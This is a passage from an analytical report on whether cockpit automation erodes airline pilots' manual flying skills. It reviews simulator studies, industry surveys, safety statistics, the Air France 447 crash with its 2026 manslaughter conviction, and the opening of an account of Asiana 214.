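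With 16 pilots, a correlation of .56 is a very imprecise estimate. The usual way to calculate a range for it is Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which converts .56 to 0.633. The standard error is 1/√(16 − 3), or 0.277, so the 95 percent interval for z is 0.089 to 1.176, which corresponds to correlations from about .09 to .83. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so mind-wandering could account for less than 1 percent of the differences in navigation errors or more than two thirds.

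Mind-wandering correlated even more strongly (.76) with the number of stall warnings that pilots set off after losing their airspeed readings. The same method gives a range of about .42 to .91, but the result depends heavily on the few pilots who set off ten or more warnings, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

Even a precise correlation would not establish the cause. If the habit explanation is right, pilots who had followed the computer closely for years should navigate better without it, but nobody measured how these pilots had behaved on their ordinary flights. A pilot who was tired on the day of the test might both daydream more and navigate worse. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to have some pilots monitor more actively for months and then compare their navigation with other pilots'. Casner and colleagues called for research on this, and doubted that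 people could keep their minds on a machine that seldom fails.

### Pilots who had stopped flying

In the most recent study, Lubold and colleagues compared eight current airline pilots with eight who had not flown an airliner for six to 12 months and eight who had not flown one for 12 to 24 months. Half of each group used an Airbus A320 simulator and half used a Boeing 737 simulator. The pilots flew an ordinary flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles with no equipment failures, and the researchers paused it at intervals to ask them what they had done and why.

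The pilots who had been away had mainly forgotten how to work the automation. They often knew what information they wanted from the flight management computer but couldn't remember which page it was on. Three pilots in the group that had been away longest took off without switching on the flight director. One realised within seconds, but the other two took 10 to 15 seconds and then had to ask the copilot where the switch was. On the 737, pilots who had been away took about nine minutes longer than current pilots to brief the flight and set up the cockpit.

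The pilots still remembered the normal sequence of a flight, the basic principles of how an aircraft flies, and local details such as the terrain around Phoenix. Lubold and colleagues concluded that collecting information, combining it and making estimates were more vulnerable than planning, predicting and communicating. The losses rarely affected the flight. All 24 pilots met the altitude limits on the descent and flew a stable approach to landing.

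One common error, programming a holding pattern incorrectly, had no clear connection with time away. Half the pilots made it when a controller told them to hold: three of the eight current pilots, six of the eight who had been away for six to 12 months, and three of those who had been away longest. All the pilots appeared to check the pattern on the map display, but those who got it wrong had not compared it properly with the chart. Three discovered the mistake only when the researchers asked how they had checked the pattern. This looks more like a failure to monitor than skill decay. More practice at entering holding patterns might prevent some of these errors, but a careful comparison with the chart would have caught them.

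Eleven of the pilots who had been away came back five months later for a similar flight. Several forgot settings they had remembered the first time, and one had to abandon the approach because the aircraft was not ready for landing. But four of the six who had got the holding pattern wrong now got it right, apparently because they remembered their mistake. No current pilots took the second test, so it is hard to separate the effects of five more months away from those of having done the test before.

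One result from the second test should be set aside because the researchers made an arithmetic error. A controller asked the pilots to climb from 26,000 to 32,000 feet within three minutes. Five agreed, and the researchers reported that three of them miscalculated the rate of climb, and took this as possible evidence of decay. But the researchers treated the climb as 5,000 feet, which gives a rate of 1,666 feet a minute. The climb is 6,000 feet, so the correct rate is 2,000. If they marked the pilots against the wrong figure, some of those three may have been right.

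The groups also differed in age, averaging about 53 for the current pilots, 63 for the middle group and 65 for the longest-absent group. Some of the slowness that the researchers attributed to time away may therefore be due to age. They estimated that a reliable statistical test would have needed 32 pilots, and relied mainly on their reading of the interviews.

A more basic problem with using this study to judge the effects of automation is that pilots on a long break stop practising everything, including how to use the automation. A working pilot uses the flight management computer every day and loses practice only in the jobs it has taken over. The knowledge that faded most in this study is therefore what a working pilot keeps fresh. The study also never took the flight management computer away, so it cannot show whether relying on the computer weakens the ability to navigate without it.

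### Kinds of skill and amounts of practice

The idea that cognitive skill fades faster than hand-eye skill rests mainly on two studies, one by Mengelkoch and colleagues and one by Casner and colleagues, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. Casner's pilots had not practised the two skills equally. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director to keep in practice, but none practised navigating by VOR. They may have navigated badly simply because they had not used VOR for years, and their hand-eye skill might have faded as much after the same neglect.

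Mengelkoch's study avoids this problem because its trainees practised neither skill for four months. They lost more of their procedures than of their control of the aircraft, which suggests that the kind of skill matters. But they were not airline pilots with thousands of hours of experience, and four months is short compared with a career spent supervising automation. Together, the two studies make it likely that cognitive skill fades more readily than manual skill, but they don't measure how fast it fades in pilots who fly every week.

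If that is right, hand-flying with the flight director on is poor practice for much of what a pilot needs when the automation fails. Casner and colleagues doubted that it even maintains instrument scanning skills. They recommended some additional practice flying on raw data, and more frequent practice in navigating and diagnosing faults. Pilots could do part of the navigation and diagnosis practice on a desktop simulator.

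They also warned that their finding about hand-eye skill applies only to pilots who had once mastered it. All 16 pilots in the study had trained extensively on raw instrument data before they moved to automated aircraft.

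## Surveys and records from airline operations

Simulator tests measure skill directly, but the largest involved only 126 pilots. Surveys reach thousands of pilots around the world, and safety records cover millions of flights. Neither measures how well pilots fly by hand, so they are more useful for learning how much practice pilots get and what goes wrong on real flights.

### Pilots' accounts of their own skill

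According to Gillen, 43 percent of the pilots who responded to the *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998), by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, said that their manual flying skills had declined since they started flying advanced aircraft. For this often-quoted survey figure, investigators sent out 5,023 questionnaires through the safety departments of Asia-Pacific airlines and got back 1,268, or 25 percent, mostly from Boeing pilots.

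Three quarters of the pilots did not reply, and those who worried about automation may have been more likely to. But pilots outside Australia had to return the form in a sealed envelope through their airline's safety department, which may have discouraged some from admitting a weakness. So the 43 percent could be too high or too low. It also doesn't measure the size of the decline. The pilots compared their present flying with their memory of how they used to fly, and the captains, who averaged 46 years old, may have blamed automation for some of the effects of age.

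The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, ran a larger survey in 2019 and published the results in its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020). It sent 42 questions to more than 8,000 people in the industry, and 5,650 pilots responded, although only about 3,400 were still answering towards the end. Of those, 68 percent rated their manual flying good or very good, and fewer than 4 percent rated it weak or insufficient. IATA noted that instructors' grades from simulator sessions were less favourable, much as Gillen's pilots had overrated their raw-data flying.

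None of the survey's 42 questions asked pilots whether their own flying had got worse, but IATA concluded that the survey confirmed a decline in manual skills among a significant number of pilots. One question asked pilots to rank the causes of degradation, which assumes that it had occurred. Some pilots wrote comments describing a decline, but volunteered comments cannot show how common it is.

The answers about particular tasks are more informative. When asked where they felt less competent, 45 percent of pilots chose handling failures that affect the flight controls, 32 percent chose flying at high speed and high altitude, and only 9 percent chose basic handling of pitch and thrust. High altitude is also where pilots get the least practice. Of 3,778 pilots, 168 reported recent hand-flying in high cruise, and fewer than a fifth said their manual training in the simulator covered cruise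 at all. Many of these pilots may never have learned to fly a jet by hand at that altitude, in which case their lack of confidence there isn't a sign of skill decay.

### How much hand-flying airlines allow

More than half of the pilots who answered IATA's question about raw-data approaches (1,650 of 3,113) said they flew none. The answers about flying with only the autopilot off are harder to interpret. Nineteen percent said they never flew an approach that way, and 16 percent said they always did. Since pilots land by hand on most flights, respondents probably differed on whether to count the last few hundred feet.

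Airline policy makes a large difference. In all, 36 percent of pilots said their airline allowed and supported manual flying without limitations, but the share was 57 percent among pilots in Europe and 13 percent among those in the Middle East and North Africa. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on who replied. Pilots in the Middle East and North Africa made up a quarter of the sample, and those in North America only 4 percent. When IATA asked what most degrades manual flying, 35 percent of those who ranked airline policy put it first, and 23 percent of those who ranked lack of practice put that first.

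Pilots also have good reasons to leave the autopilot on, including bad weather, heavy traffic and fatigue. 79 percent said that if they lost track of what was happening, they would keep the automation engaged until they had worked it out. Nearly all of these pilots said this was to reduce their workload, and only 6 percent cited a lack of confidence in their own flying. This fits the simulator evidence that automation frees pilots to think about the flight as a whole.

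Relying on automation is different from losing skill, although official discussions often join the two. A working paper from the United Nations civil aviation agency (ICAO, 2019) proposed a panel on training and licensing that would address automation dependency and recommend ways to maintain manual skills. According to *ICAO Study* (Massy-Beresford and Broderick), an ICAO working group has since found that training and guidance had not kept up with flight-deck technology, leaving many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand-flying. *Automation Dependence Evident Globally, ICAO Study Suggests* (Massy-Beresford) describes the dependence as worldwide. Evidence that pilots rely too much on automation does not establish that they fly poorly by hand, because a pilot who uses the autopilot all day might still fly well without it.

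### What airlines know about their pilots

Airlines could settle much of this by measuring how well their pilots fly by hand, but few seem to have done so. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which brought together US officials, airlines, manufacturers and researchers, interviewed eleven aircraft operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. Almost all of them mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few could offer direct evidence because airlines did not usually collect data on those skills. They also disagreed about what the skills were and how good a pilot needed to be at them.

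Sunjoo Advani's firm, International Development of Technology, surveyed heads of training, training managers and chief pilots. He presented the results in late 2025 in a talk developed with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), 30 percent of respondents admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. All the European airlines said they knew how proficient their pilots were, but Advani questioned some of their answers because they relied on monitoring by safety departments rather than training departments.

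Halldale's summary gives the number of airlines as 22, but the main text gives 23. The reported percentages fit 23, since seven of 23 airlines is 30 percent and four of 23 is 17 percent, the reported share that trained manual flying only in simulators. No whole number of airlines out of 22 rounds to either figure. With either sample size, one airline's answer changes a result by more than four percentage points, and the managers were describing their pilots rather than testing them.

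Advani also presented data on how pilots flew at one large airline outside Europe. After disconnecting the autopilot on the approach, 25 to 30 percent of them began to use a lot of rudder, and some pushed it back and forth. A large jet with all engines running normally needs little rudder until the landing itself, and repeated rudder swings can make the aircraft yaw and roll. The landings that followed were not necessarily bad.

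This is better evidence than opinion because it comes from what pilots did on the controls. But Halldale gives no number of pilots or flights, no threshold for excessive rudder, and no comparison with earlier years or with pilots who flew by hand more often. The pilots may have lost the habit of keeping their feet still or never learned it, and the airline may be unusual.

### The fear of being flagged

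Pilots who want to practise flying by hand may worry about getting into trouble. Under flight data monitoring, airlines routinely analyse recordings of their flights for deviations from set limits, such as flying too fast on the approach. Hand-flying is usually less precise than the autopilot, so a pilot who practises is more likely to exceed a limit. The consequences vary by airline. Pilots who commented in IATA's survey mentioned phone calls from the safety department, warning letters and, at one airline, dismissals. Several said that their manuals appeared to encourage manual flying while managers punished the resulting mistakes.

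In the same survey, 37 percent of pilots said they had at some time been reluctant to disengage the autopilot. Their reasons included flight data monitoring, fatigue, weather and the attitude of the other pilot, but IATA did not publish a count of each. Comments in Advani's survey of managers described the fear of showing up in the data as "quite high". The fear is clearly real, but nobody knows how much hand-flying it prevents. Some airlines also prohibit manual practice on passenger flights, although regulators in the United States and Europe recommend opportunities for it.

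If pilots avoid hand-flying so that their deviations aren't recorded, the data also become a poor guide to their skill. An airline that finds few hand-flown approaches outside its limits may have excellent pilots, or pilots who switch off the autopilot only when the runway is straight ahead in good weather. To tell the difference, it would have to record how often and in what conditions pilots fly by hand, as well as how often they exceed a limit. IATA recommended that airlines use the data to track manual flying without punishing pilots for the results.

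### Handling errors in accidents and incidents

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group also compared four kinds of safety record. It reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide, and 734 voluntary reports from people in US aviation, mainly pilots. It also had summaries from trained observers who watched crews on 9,155 ordinary flights. Investigators had identified a manual handling error in more than 60 percent of the accidents.

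The group selected accidents that involved the management of the flight path, so that figure is not a share of all airline accidents. It also defined handling errors broadly, counting wrong flap or power settings and even a missed taxiway. In some of the accidents, the pilots failed to take control because they hadn't noticed that the autopilot or autothrottle had disconnected, which is a failure of monitoring. The group found that in more than half of the accidents, pilots had been out of the control loop and unprepared to take over.

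*Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* (Thomas, 2021) cites IATA figures in which manual handling errors contributed to 39 percent of accidents in 2020 and to half of the fatal accidents over five years. But weak safety management contributed to 71 percent of those fatal accidents, and weak regulatory oversight to 65 percent. An accident can be counted under several factors, so these percentages are not shares of the blame.

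None of these figures shows that pilots fly worse than they used to. Showing that would require a comparison with pilots less accustomed to automation. Puentes made such a comparison in *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, using voluntary reports of hand-flown approaches that had become unstable, and found no significant difference between pilots of traditional and advanced flight decks. This is only weak evidence against a decline, because pilots choose what to report and the reports don't show how often each group flew by hand. If one group hand-flew half as many approaches as the other, but each was twice as likely to become unstable, both groups would have the same number of unstable approaches to report.

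The observed flights avoid the problem of self-reporting, and one result matches the simulator tests. When an approach was unstable, only 3 percent of crews abandoned it and climbed away, and 98 percent of those climbs exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Pilots in Casner's 747 simulator also had trouble with speed on the missed approach. But the 98 percent figure does not separate climbs flown by hand from those flown on autopilot. Crews also seldom fly this manoeuvre on any aircraft, so automation may have little to do with the result.

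Safety records are weakest on what pilots do well. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found very few sources that describe pilots overcoming a problem, though its own data suggest that they often do. Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on about 20 percent of ordinary flights, and presumably almost none of those flights were investigated. Malfunctions were also a factor in more than half of the major incidents, which the crews survived, but in only 15 percent of the accidents. Accident files contain the takeovers that failed, so working out how often pilots fail when they take over would also require counting the takeovers that succeeded.

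### Safer flights and weaker pilots

Flying has become much safer as automation has spread. In 2013, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group described the commercial accident rate as the lowest ever. The fatal accident rate has since fallen by more than a third, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025 (IATA, 2026). The year 2025 was only the second, after 2020, in which no airliner crashed because its crew lost control in flight.

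The rate for all accidents, including those without deaths, has changed less. It was 1.32 per million flights in 2025, slightly above the average of 1.27 for 2021–2025. The ten-year average in IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) is 1.31. Inflation may partly explain this. An event can count as an accident if the damage costs more than $1 million, and IATA has not raised that threshold since 2005, so milder events now qualify.

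Automation contributed to the improvement. The 2013 working group found that it had reduced pilots' workload and made flying more precise. The group also cited US Airways flight 1549, which landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing thrust in both engines. The Airbus's computers helped by guarding against a stall.

But much else changed over the same years. The group also credited better training, procedures and safety data, and noted that mandatory terrain warnings, which alert pilots but don't fly the aircraft, had greatly reduced the risk of flying a working aircraft into the ground. Regional differences also suggest that automation is only part of the explanation. In 2021–2025, according to IATA, airlines based in Africa had 5.37 accidents per million jet flights, compared with 0.14 for those in North Asia. Differences in the age and equipment of the jets may explain some of this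 nearly forty-fold gap, but probably not all of it. Maintenance, training, airports and government oversight differ too.

The accident rate can also fall while pilots' hand-flying gets worse, because automation can make emergencies rarer but leave pilots less able to handle them. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

| | Little automation | More automation, weaker skill | More automation, skill maintained |
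|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies that require hand-flying, per million flights | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Share that end in an accident | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Resulting accidents per million flights | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the middle column, pilots are twice as likely to fail in an emergency as they were before, yet the accident rate has fallen by more than half. Half of the remaining accidents would not happen if pilots had kept their skill. An airline that looked only at its accident rate might conclude that its pilots needed no more practice. Real accident rates cannot show whether the middle or the right-hand column is closer to the truth, because nobody counts the emergencies that crews handle well.

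## The crash of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected at 35,000 feet, and within about a minute of taking over by hand the pilots had let the plane stall. Investigators examined this failed takeover as well as others that succeeded. People often cite the crash as proof that automation makes pilots forget how to fly.

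The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigator. BEA recovered both flight recorders from the seabed almost two years after the crash. The report's evidence points more to the pilots never having practised what they needed to do than to their having forgotten it.

### From disconnection to impact

An A330 calculates its airspeed partly from the readings of three Pitot probes, small tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Heaters keep the probes clear, but near tropical storms ice crystals can build up inside faster than the heaters melt them. The measured pressure then drops, and so does the displayed speed. The ice usually clears within a minute or two. Air France had already decided to replace the probes on its long-haul Airbuses with a newer type. The first batch arrived six days before the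 crash, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began. The co-pilot in the right seat was flying, and a more experienced co-pilot in the left seat was monitoring.

At 02:10:05 UTC, the autopilot disconnected because the measured speeds no longer agreed. The autothrust disconnected soon after. The flying pilot said "I have the controls" as the aircraft rolled about eight degrees to the right.

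The false speeds also changed how the aircraft responded to him. On an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. In the usual mode, normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When they reject the airspeed readings, they switch to alternate law. In the version that applied here, the computers warn of a stall but no longer prevent it, and sideways movements of the stick act directly on the surfaces that roll the aircraft.

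The pilot flying moved the stick rapidly from side to side, almost to its limits, and pulled it back. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute. At that height a jet has little spare thrust, so it can climb that fast only by losing speed. When BEA simulated the same moments without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed.

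The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. By 02:10:49 he had the roll under control and had lowered the nose to about six degrees above the horizon, and the speed display on the left side was working again. Two seconds later, at about 37,500 feet, the stall warning began to sound continuously.

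To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose to reduce the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flying pilot instead applied full thrust and kept making nose-up inputs. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall with its nose still high. By about 02:11:06 all three displayed speeds agreed again, at 185 knots, so the original fault had lasted roughly a minute.

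The captain came back at about 02:11:42, and the co-pilots told him they had lost control. The aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. Neither co-pilot had mentioned the stall warning, and the captain did not identify the stall either. At 02:14:28 the aircraft hit the sea with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon. It was descending at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots, and moving forward at 107 knots, so the air was meeting the wings from well below even though the nose pointed up.

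### Crews that met the same failure

The BEA studied 13 other flights on which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, and every crew later re-engaged it. Five crews deliberately descended after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. Apart from these descents, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their cruising altitude.

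BEA found no sign that any of these successful crews had applied the official procedure, which is to switch off the autopilot, flight director and autothrust and set a known pitch and thrust. Four crews had not recognised the failure as unreliable airspeed. The flying pilots mostly held the usual cruise attitude or descended to gain a margin. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, but only one activation resulted from a distinct movement of the controls, and turbulence caused the others.

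A Brazilian crew came closer to disaster in November 2003. When their TAM A330 lost its autopilot at 36,000 feet, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time they pushed the nose down hard. The flight was rough enough to lift people out of their seats, but the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

The 13 flights show that pilots could survive this failure without diagnosing it, as long as they left the pitch more or less alone. An explanation of the crash therefore has to account for why a pilot raised the nose and kept it there. The flights do not show how often crews cope with the failure, because BEA chose flights for which it had both recordings and the crew's own reports.

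### Startle and poor coordination

The BEA considered the pilots' surprise normal for any crew on a quiet night flight. The flying pilot had also been worrying about the storms ahead. He had suggested climbing above the cloud, but the captain went to rest without giving him a clear answer. The ice made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, so he may have pulled back on the stick partly to regain height the plane had not lost.

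This explains the first pull better than the ones that followed. The BEA suggested that he might have been concentrating on the roll, carrying out his earlier plan to climb without quite meaning to, or too overloaded to monitor the pitch. It ruled out a bad seating position with reasonable certainty. He never said what he was trying to do, so the recordings don't establish why he pulled back.

The monitoring pilot noticed the climb about 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and had a chance to stop it, but he didn't give his colleague a pitch or an altitude to aim for. Once the nose started to come down, he turned his attention back to the fault. He switched the flying pilot's display to another source of airspeed, which made matters worse because the old source was about to recover and the new one was still wrong. He then began calling the captain. At 02:11:37 he took control, but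 the flying pilot took it back almost at once without saying so. Sidesticks also make it hard for one pilot to see what the other is doing, especially at night.

Some of this confusion began before the emergency. The captain had left the less experienced co-pilot in charge but had not said so in front of both men. The more experienced co-pilot gradually took the lead, although nobody had formally given it to him. Air France did not specifically train co-pilots to stand in for a captain.

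Better teamwork might well have saved the flight, since one pilot noticed the climb while there was still time to stop it. But once the stall warning began, someone also had to recognise what it meant and know how to respond.

### Displays and warnings

The A330's computers had detected the sudden fall in measured speed, but the cockpit's fault display did not show this. It listed the consequences, such as the loss of autothrust and the change to alternate law, which could easily look like separate faults. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

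The fault display gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have encouraged the flying pilot to worry about going too fast. After the stall warning had been sounding for 51 seconds, he said he had the impression that they "have speed". He then reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

The flight director was probably a worse influence. It disappeared when the speeds disagreed and later came back on its own, now set to hold a climb, at first of 6,000 feet a minute and later of 1,400, instead of the cruise altitude. It stayed on for most of the continuous stall warning, and BEA thought the flying pilot had probably tried to follow it. The crew never started the procedure that includes switching it off.

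The stall warning's threshold depends on the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound, so falsely low speed readings can silence it. In the first 15 seconds the warning sounded twice, for about a second or less each time, when it should have sounded for longer. The monitoring pilot asked "What is that?" and may have dismissed it.

The warning also stops if all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots. Designers did this to prevent false alarms, because the sensors that measure angle of attack need enough airflow to give a valid reading. The warning stopped at about the moment the captain returned, while the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the flying pilot lowered the nose half a minute later, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who did not know this logic could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

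That trap may help explain why the captain never understood the situation, but it can't explain how the stall began, because the warning had already sounded correctly for 54 seconds without a break. The flight directors also came back on the other flights, and many crews in similar incidents doubted the stall warning, but the crews didn't hold the nose up. Nearly all the pilots in Casner's 747 simulator also lowered the nose at the first stall warning.

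### What the pilots had practised

The three pilots' training records show what they had done in airliner simulators.

| | Captain | Monitoring co-pilot | Flying co-pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58 | 37 | 32 |
| Total flying hours | 10,988 | 6,547 | 2,936 |
| Hours on type | 1,747 | 4,479 | 807 |
| Landings in past 30 days | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A330 exercise in unreliable airspeed | March 2008 | December 2008 | February 2009 |
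| Stall-related exercises | A300, at 33,000 feet; A320, twice | A320, once | A320, twice |

All three pilots had practised losing their airspeed readings within the previous 15 months, but the exercise was little like what happened over the Atlantic. It began just after take-off, because Air France considered failures near the ground the most critical. The aircraft stayed in normal law, no alarm sounded, and Air France pilots told BEA that the exercise involved little or no surprise. In cruise, the same failure set off a string of alarms and messages, which may be why the crew did not connect it with the procedure they had practised.

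The co-pilots did their stall exercises while training on the A320, the monitoring pilot in 1998 and the flying pilot in 2004. The exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, and the trainees knew what was coming. Air France did not repeat them when pilots moved to the A330 or in recurrent training. Simulators of the time could not have taught recovery from a full stall, because they had no data on how the aircraft behaved in one. Pilots could not learn the skill on the job either, because they cruise on autopilot.

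In cruise, an increase of about 1.5 degrees in the angle of attack is enough to set off the stall warning, and the engines have much less power in reserve than at low altitude. Under the stall procedure then in force, pilots were to lower the nose and apply full thrust together, and expect to lose very little height. That can work at 10,000 feet, but at 37,500 feet the pilot has to descend to regain speed.

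The flying pilot applied full thrust and seemed puzzled when it had no effect. The BEA thought he might also have been aiming for a pitch of 12.5 degrees, which he could have remembered from the stall-warning procedure for take-off. If so, he was applying his training in a situation it did not fit.

Some of what pilots learned was also misleading. Theory courses taught that stalling from too much speed was as dangerous as stalling from too little, and pilots tended to associate vibration with overspeed. Yet Airbuses with computerised controls do not vibrate in this way at high speed. At a training conference six months before the crash, Airbus warned airlines that pilots might confuse low-speed and high-speed vibration, but didn't mention that only the low-speed kind could happen on these aircraft.

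Automation was part of the reason for this gap in training. Airbus's training manual described practice in recovering from unusual attitudes as superfluous, because the aircraft's protections would prevent such attitudes. But iced airspeed probes could remove the stall protection and disconnect the autopilot at the same moment, leaving the pilot to fly manually. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of gap in 1983.

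### Forgotten or never learned

There is some evidence for skill decay. One co-pilot had made one landing in the past month and the other had made two, about as few as the long-haul first officers who flew less accurately in the Munich tests. The monitoring pilot had flown the outward leg to Rio because he needed a recent landing to keep his qualification valid. The flying pilot's first control movements were as coarse as those of a novice or an out-of-practice expert. In 2006, an internal Air France review had found that flying skills were sometimes weak among long-haul pilots and pilots trained from scratch for airline work.

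All three men had also learned to recover from a stall in light aircraft. Most pilots seldom or never experience another, so they may well become slower to recognise one. The captain had practised a stall at 33,000 feet in about 1990. The other two apparently had no such practice, so only he could have forgotten how to handle a high-altitude stall in a jet. He did not reach the cockpit until the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute.

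Neither co-pilot had practised handling a stall or an airspeed failure in a jet at cruising altitude, so there is no record that they ever had this skill to lose. More hand-flown approaches might have made the flying pilot's roll control smoother, but he had regained control of roll before the continuous stall warning began. Those approaches would not have taught him what pitch to hold at 37,000 feet.

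An older crash is also evidence against skill decay as the main explanation. In December 1974, the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 took off from New York without switching on the heating for the Pitot probes. As the probes iced up, the displayed airspeed became far too high. The stick shaker warned of a stall, but the pilots mistook the shaking for high-speed vibration and tried to slow down. The aircraft stalled at about 24,800 feet and crashed. A 727 has far less automation than an A330, so the crew presumably had plenty of practice at hand-flying. US investigators recommended that pilots be reminded to rely on pitch when airspeed readings are unreliable.

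Lack of training does not fully explain the Air France 447 crash either. The crews of the 13 other flights presumably had no more practice at altitude, and four of those flights were Air France's own. Most likely, none of these pilots had a well-rehearsed response, so the outcome depended heavily on what they happened to do in the first few seconds. Most did little, and their aircraft stayed more or less steady. The pilot flying Flight 447 pulled back on the stick, and neither he nor his colleague knew enough about flying at that altitude to see how quickly the climb would end in a stall.

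"Never learned" here means never practised. Licence courses covered the theory of high-altitude flight, and Air France's aeronautical manual had 38 pages on the physics. BEA concluded that the crew had probably not absorbed the theory well enough. It did not firmly decide whether pilots' flying skills had decayed or had never been acquired, and wrote that training practices limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain" basic flying skills.

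The BEA found that pilots' training included no hand-flying at high altitude, that exercises were too predictable to startle anyone, and that simulators could not reproduce a full stall. It made 41 safety recommendations, several of them on initial and recurrent training and on making simulators and exercises more realistic. Others covered the captain's relief, cockpit displays and how airlines learn from incidents. Regulators later changed the training rules.

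### The conviction of Air France and Airbus

The BEA investigates accidents only to make flying safer and does not assign blame. A criminal court, by contrast, has to decide whether the defendants were legally at fault and whether their fault contributed to the deaths. The pilots died in the crash, and the defendants were Air France and Airbus.

French judges have disagreed about the answer. Investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, but an appeal chamber sent it to trial in May 2021, according to a chronology from the Paris Court of Appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023. It found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. Prosecutors appealed, and after a two-month hearing in late 2025 the Court of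 Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and fined each the maximum of €225,000.

In a summary of its reasons, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Cour d'appel de Paris found two faults by Air France. The airline had given its pilots no training, or unsuitable training, for the situation they met, and it had made poor use of its crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

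According to the BEA, Air France crews on A330s and A340s reported nine losses of reliable airspeed in cruise between May 2008 and March 2009, seven of them with a stall warning. After the crash, the airline searched its flight data and found six more. In autumn 2008 it had judged that the incidents reported by then posed no immediate danger, partly because the pilots it interviewed had not suggested any. That November it sent its A330 and A340 pilots a note describing six of the incidents, but the note did not repeat the procedure for handling them or explain when to use it.

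The court found four faults by Airbus:

- It had not provided a message on the fault display explaining the cause of the failure in the first seconds.
- It had not introduced a new stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It had classified the loss of airspeed readings as "major" when it should have been "hazardous", which would have allowed regulators to order corrective action, including on training.
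- It had been slow to give airlines information that they needed to train and warn their pilots.

Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the Cour d'appel de Paris held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. This can be reconciled with BEA's account, in which the pilots' own inputs put the aircraft into the stall, because the court was deciding legal responsibility. Its summary describes each company's fault as having contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and it rejected the defence's argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the accident.

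The judgment supports the view that the pilots lacked suitable training, but it provides no new measurement of their skill and doesn't show that better training would have saved this flight. The court noted experts' opinion that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, and concluded that a proper stall procedure would have enabled the crew to react correctly. BEA was more cautious about recovery after the captain returned. It thought that by the time the aircraft had fallen to about 31,500 feet, only an extremely determined crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered.

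Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court. Airbus (2026) objected that the conviction contradicted the prosecutors' submissions and the 2019 dismissal. According to Airways' *Air France Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*, the Cour de cassation will examine whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and will not reconsider the facts. It can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another trial. It does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

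## The crashes of Asiana 214 and Colgan Air 3407

Air France 447 stalled after its automation switched off. Asiana 214 lost speed while its pilots believed the autothrottle was still controlling it. Colgan Air 3407 had no autothrottle, and its captain had struggled with basic flying since before he joined the airline. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Asiana and Colgan crashes, and we can use its findings to ask what part a loss of skill played in each.

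### Asiana 214: a clear day without a glideslope

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear, but the runway's glideslope was out of service that summer, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*. The pilots had to judge their descent by eye, using lights beside the runway that turn from white to red as an aircraft sinks below the correct path.

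AOPA, a US pilots' association, reported that the pilot flying was an experienced Airbus captain learning to fly the 777. The pilot monitoring was a 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor. A first officer watched from the seat behind them.

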